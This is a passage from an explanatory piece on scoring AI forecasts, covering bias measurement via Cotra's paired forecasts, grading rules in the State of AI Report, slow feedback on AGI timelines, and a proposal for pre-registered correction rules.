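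Published scoring is the only one of the five designs that directly measures bias. The forecasts in Planned Obsolescence are a useful model because Cotra paired an easier task with a harder one in each of five areas, giving the easier task about an 80 per cent chance and the harder one about 20 per cent. If those probabilities are right, about five of the ten should happen, so a count well above or below five would suggest a bias. The score also depends on the grading rules. The State of AI Report scores 48 per cent if only full hits count and 57 per cent if partial hits get half credit.

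It is less clear whether scoring makes forecasters more accurate. Todd's forecasts improved after mistakes were discovered, but the expert panel's forecasts were again too low after the Forecasting Research Institute had published the tournament's underestimates. Feedback also comes too slowly to improve forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

An AI forecasting panel could test a correction by fixing the correction rule before the questions resolve, publishing the corrected median beside the raw one, and scoring both. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) similarly reports calibrated expert forecasts beside the experts' medians for six events.
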